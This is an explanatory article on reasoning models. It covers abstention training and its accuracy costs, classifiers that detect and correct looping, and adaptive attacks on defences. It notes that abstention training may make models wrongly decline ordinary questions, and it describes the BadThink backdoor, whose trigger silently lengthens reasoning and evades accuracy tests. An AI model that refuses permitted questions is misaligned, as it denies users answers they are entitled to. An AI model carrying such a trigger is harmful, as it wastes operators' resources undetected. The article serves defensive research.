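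Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal. That is fair for the easier tests, where accuracy fell by at most five points, but the three Qwen models lost seven to ten points on AMC. The AMC figures are somewhat noisy because the test has only 40 questions, and each model answered them eight times. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. With half the training set unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on answerable questions fell from 36 to 25 percent.

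The reward itself helps explain the loss. Let *u* be the chance that a question has no answer, and *p* the model's chance of solving it if it has one. Declining earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*, so declining pays better when

*u* > (1 − *u*)*p*

If 10 percent of the questions are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should decline whenever *p* is below 11 percent. If half are unanswerable, it should decline everything it isn't certain to solve. The conflict shrinks as the model gets better at recognising faults, but on hard problems it is difficult for the model to tell a fault from a step it has missed.

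Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the lost answers were wrongful refusals and how many were mistakes. In the study's most striking result, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained only on mathematics, declined 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But their answerable test questions were all about mathematics or physics, so the model may also have begun to wrongly decline ordinary factual questions.

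The study doesn't measure the length of the reasoning, either. In its published example, the model writes a good deal of algebra before it replies "I don't know". Tsvilodub and colleagues found that rewarding correct abstention hardly shortened the reasoning until they added a length penalty. With both rewards and a penalty (λ) of 0.0001 per token, a model receives a reward of 0.97 for abstaining from an ill-posed question after 300 tokens, but only 0.50 after 5,000. A guess after 300 tokens receives −0.03. Without the reward for abstention, the penalty would encourage faster guesses.

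### Steering a model out of loops

Some hostile inputs make a model repeat the same text until it reaches a limit. In their survey of resource-consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues argue that changes to training may prevent such loops more reliably than corrections made while the model is writing. One method randomly hides repeated words from the model during training so that it relies on them less. But researchers have done this work mainly on conventional text models and know much less about loops in reasoning models.

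Some of the same researchers later tried to correct loops without retraining the model (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Reasoning Goes Astray*). They trained a small classifier on the model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token as it writes the next. The classifier estimates whether the model is answering directly, reflecting usefully, reflecting too much or looping. Its inputs are how attention shifts between the prompt and the model's own text, how similarly the model treats words that occur in both, and how much the model has written. If the classifier detects looping or too much reflection with high confidence, the software adjusts the attention towards its normal pattern.

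The classifier reached an average accuracy score (micro-F1) of 89.8 percent across five models. The adjustment reduced the share of responses that looped by an average of 9.8 percentage points and had little effect on ordinary requests. Only someone who runs the model can use this method, because it changes the model's internal calculations.

To save computation, the classifier runs only each time the text doubles in length. A loop that begins between the checks at 16,384 and 32,768 tokens could therefore waste up to 16,000 tokens. The researchers found that warning signs often appear before the repetition, which may reduce this risk. A valid Sudoku is a harder case, because a model making progress on one is reflecting usefully by the researchers' definition.

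### An attacker who adapts

*Inducing Overthink* recommends training models on incomplete or contradictory premises and penalising redundant reasoning, but only as an idea for future work. Nobody appears to have published a test of such training against saturation attacks.

A convincing test of retraining would have to let the attacker adapt. A retrained model may resist only the hostile inputs covered in its training, and a genetic search can look for new ones with about 60 queries. Researchers would need to repeat that search on the retrained model and check its accuracy on legitimate problems that require long reasoning. They should also test it on valid puzzles, since an attacker can switch to those once a model declines ill-posed questions. Yang and colleagues make their puzzles with a program that needs no feedback from any model, so retraining the target would not make new puzzles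 harder to produce.

Research on prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in text that a model reads, shows why defences need testing against adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), every type of defence let more attacks through when the attacker adapted to it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training a model to keep its internal activity similar with and without an attack. On five families of reasoning models, this method and a rival both worked against fixed attacks, but this method did better on nearly all the target models when another model had learned to attack them.

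The same approach might work against decoy tasks, because the request without the decoy shows how the model should reason. It would be harder to use against a hostile puzzle sent on its own, which has no harmless version for comparison.

Training against attacks could also increase needless refusals. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines training meant to stop models from complying with harmful requests. The training generally reduced either successful attacks or needless refusals while increasing the other, and seldom reduced both. Models trained to decline ill-posed questions may face a similar trade-off.

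An attacker who can tamper with training may add the weakness deliberately. *BadThink* (2025) describes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off. The trigger lengthens the reasoning but leaves the final answer unchanged, so accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor. Length tests would also miss it unless the inputs contained the trigger. Operators who download a model or train one on other people's data therefore need to cap its output, even if the model looks efficient in every test.
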